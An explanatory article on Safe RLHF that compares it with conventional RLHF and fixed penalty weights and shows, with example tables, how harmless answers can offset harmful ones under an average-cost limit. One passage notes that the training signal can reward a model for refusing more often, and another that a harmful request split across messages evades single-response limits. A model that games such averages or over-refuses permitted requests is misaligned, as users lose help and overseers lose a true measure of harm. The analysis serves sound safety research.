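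In the first, Dai and colleagues used conventional RLHF, with a single overall preference, on the responses from round one. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Conventional RLHF lacked the constraint, but it also had less consistent data to learn from, because people agreed with each other on only 62% of overall preferences, compared with 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements.

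The other experiment kept the separate reward and cost models but replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty weight:

| Penalty weight | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.5 | Too much emphasis on helpfulness |
| 1 or 2 | Better balance, but smaller improvements than Safe RLHF |
| 5, 10 or 100 | Too much emphasis on harmlessness |

GPT-4 judged these results by comparing each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of weight matters, and that a multiplier can save the designer from having to search for one. It is weaker evidence against fixed weights in general, since a value between 1 and 2, or between 2 and 5, might have worked better. A language model also responds to many different requests, so the best feasible policy may need little of the randomness that makes a fixed weight fail for the two-route robot.

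Dai and colleagues tested single responses, not conversations. A user could spread a harmful request over several messages, each of which gets an acceptable answer. A limit on the average harmfulness score of single responses wouldn't cover this case.

### How safe answers can offset harmful ones

The two-route robot can't make up for a crossing by being especially safe in another episode, because its cost is never below 0. In Safe RLHF, harmless responses have negative costs, which lower the average, so it can stay within the limit even if some responses are harmful.

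Suppose three language models each give ten responses, and the average cost may not exceed 0:

| Model | Costs of the ten responses | Average cost | Harmful responses | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine at −1, one at 8 | −0.1 | 1 | Yes |
| B | Six at −3, four at 4 | −0.2 | 4 | Yes |
| C | Nine at −0.1, one at 1 | 0.01 | 1 | No |

Dai and colleagues introduced the parameter d to control the probability of a harmful response, but d only limits the average cost. Model B therefore meets the limit despite giving four harmful responses, while model C exceeds it with one mildly harmful response. A stricter limit of −0.15 would exclude model A but still allow model B.

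The multiplier also rewards the model for making harmless responses even safer. With λ = 1, a response with a cost of −3 receives 2 points more than an equally helpful one with a cost of −1, although both are harmless. The model can therefore gain by refusing more often, for example, even when removing a harmful response would do more good.

A different cost would prevent this. If each harmful response had a cost of 1 and each harmless one a cost of 0, a limit of 0.02 on the average would mean that at most 2% of responses could be harmful. But a slightly rude answer would then count as much as instructions for a serious crime. To keep the difference in severity, a designer could instead set only the negative costs to 0. Models A, B and C would then have average costs of 0.8, 1.6 and 0.1, so the mildest model would have the lowest cost.

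Dai and colleagues' human judges counted harmful responses directly and found few by the end of the experiment, which suggests that offsetting didn't happen on a large scale there. But because offsetting is possible, average cost alone is not enough to show that a language model rarely causes harm, even if the cost model is accurate.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that replace the limit on expected cost. HC-RLHF (2025) uses a safety guarantee that should hold with high confidence. RAD (2026) constrains the distribution of costs, so it can distinguish models that have the same average cost but different numbers of very harmful responses.

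Other work keeps the limit on the average. *SafeDPO* (2025) solves the constrained problem with supervised learning, so it doesn't need PPO. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) starts from the same constrained problem as Dai and colleagues but proposes a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that take images as well as text and reports a better balance of helpfulness and safety than methods with a single objective.

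The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates a response. A developer could adjust the trade-off without retraining the model, but anyone who ran the model without this method would get the original behaviour.
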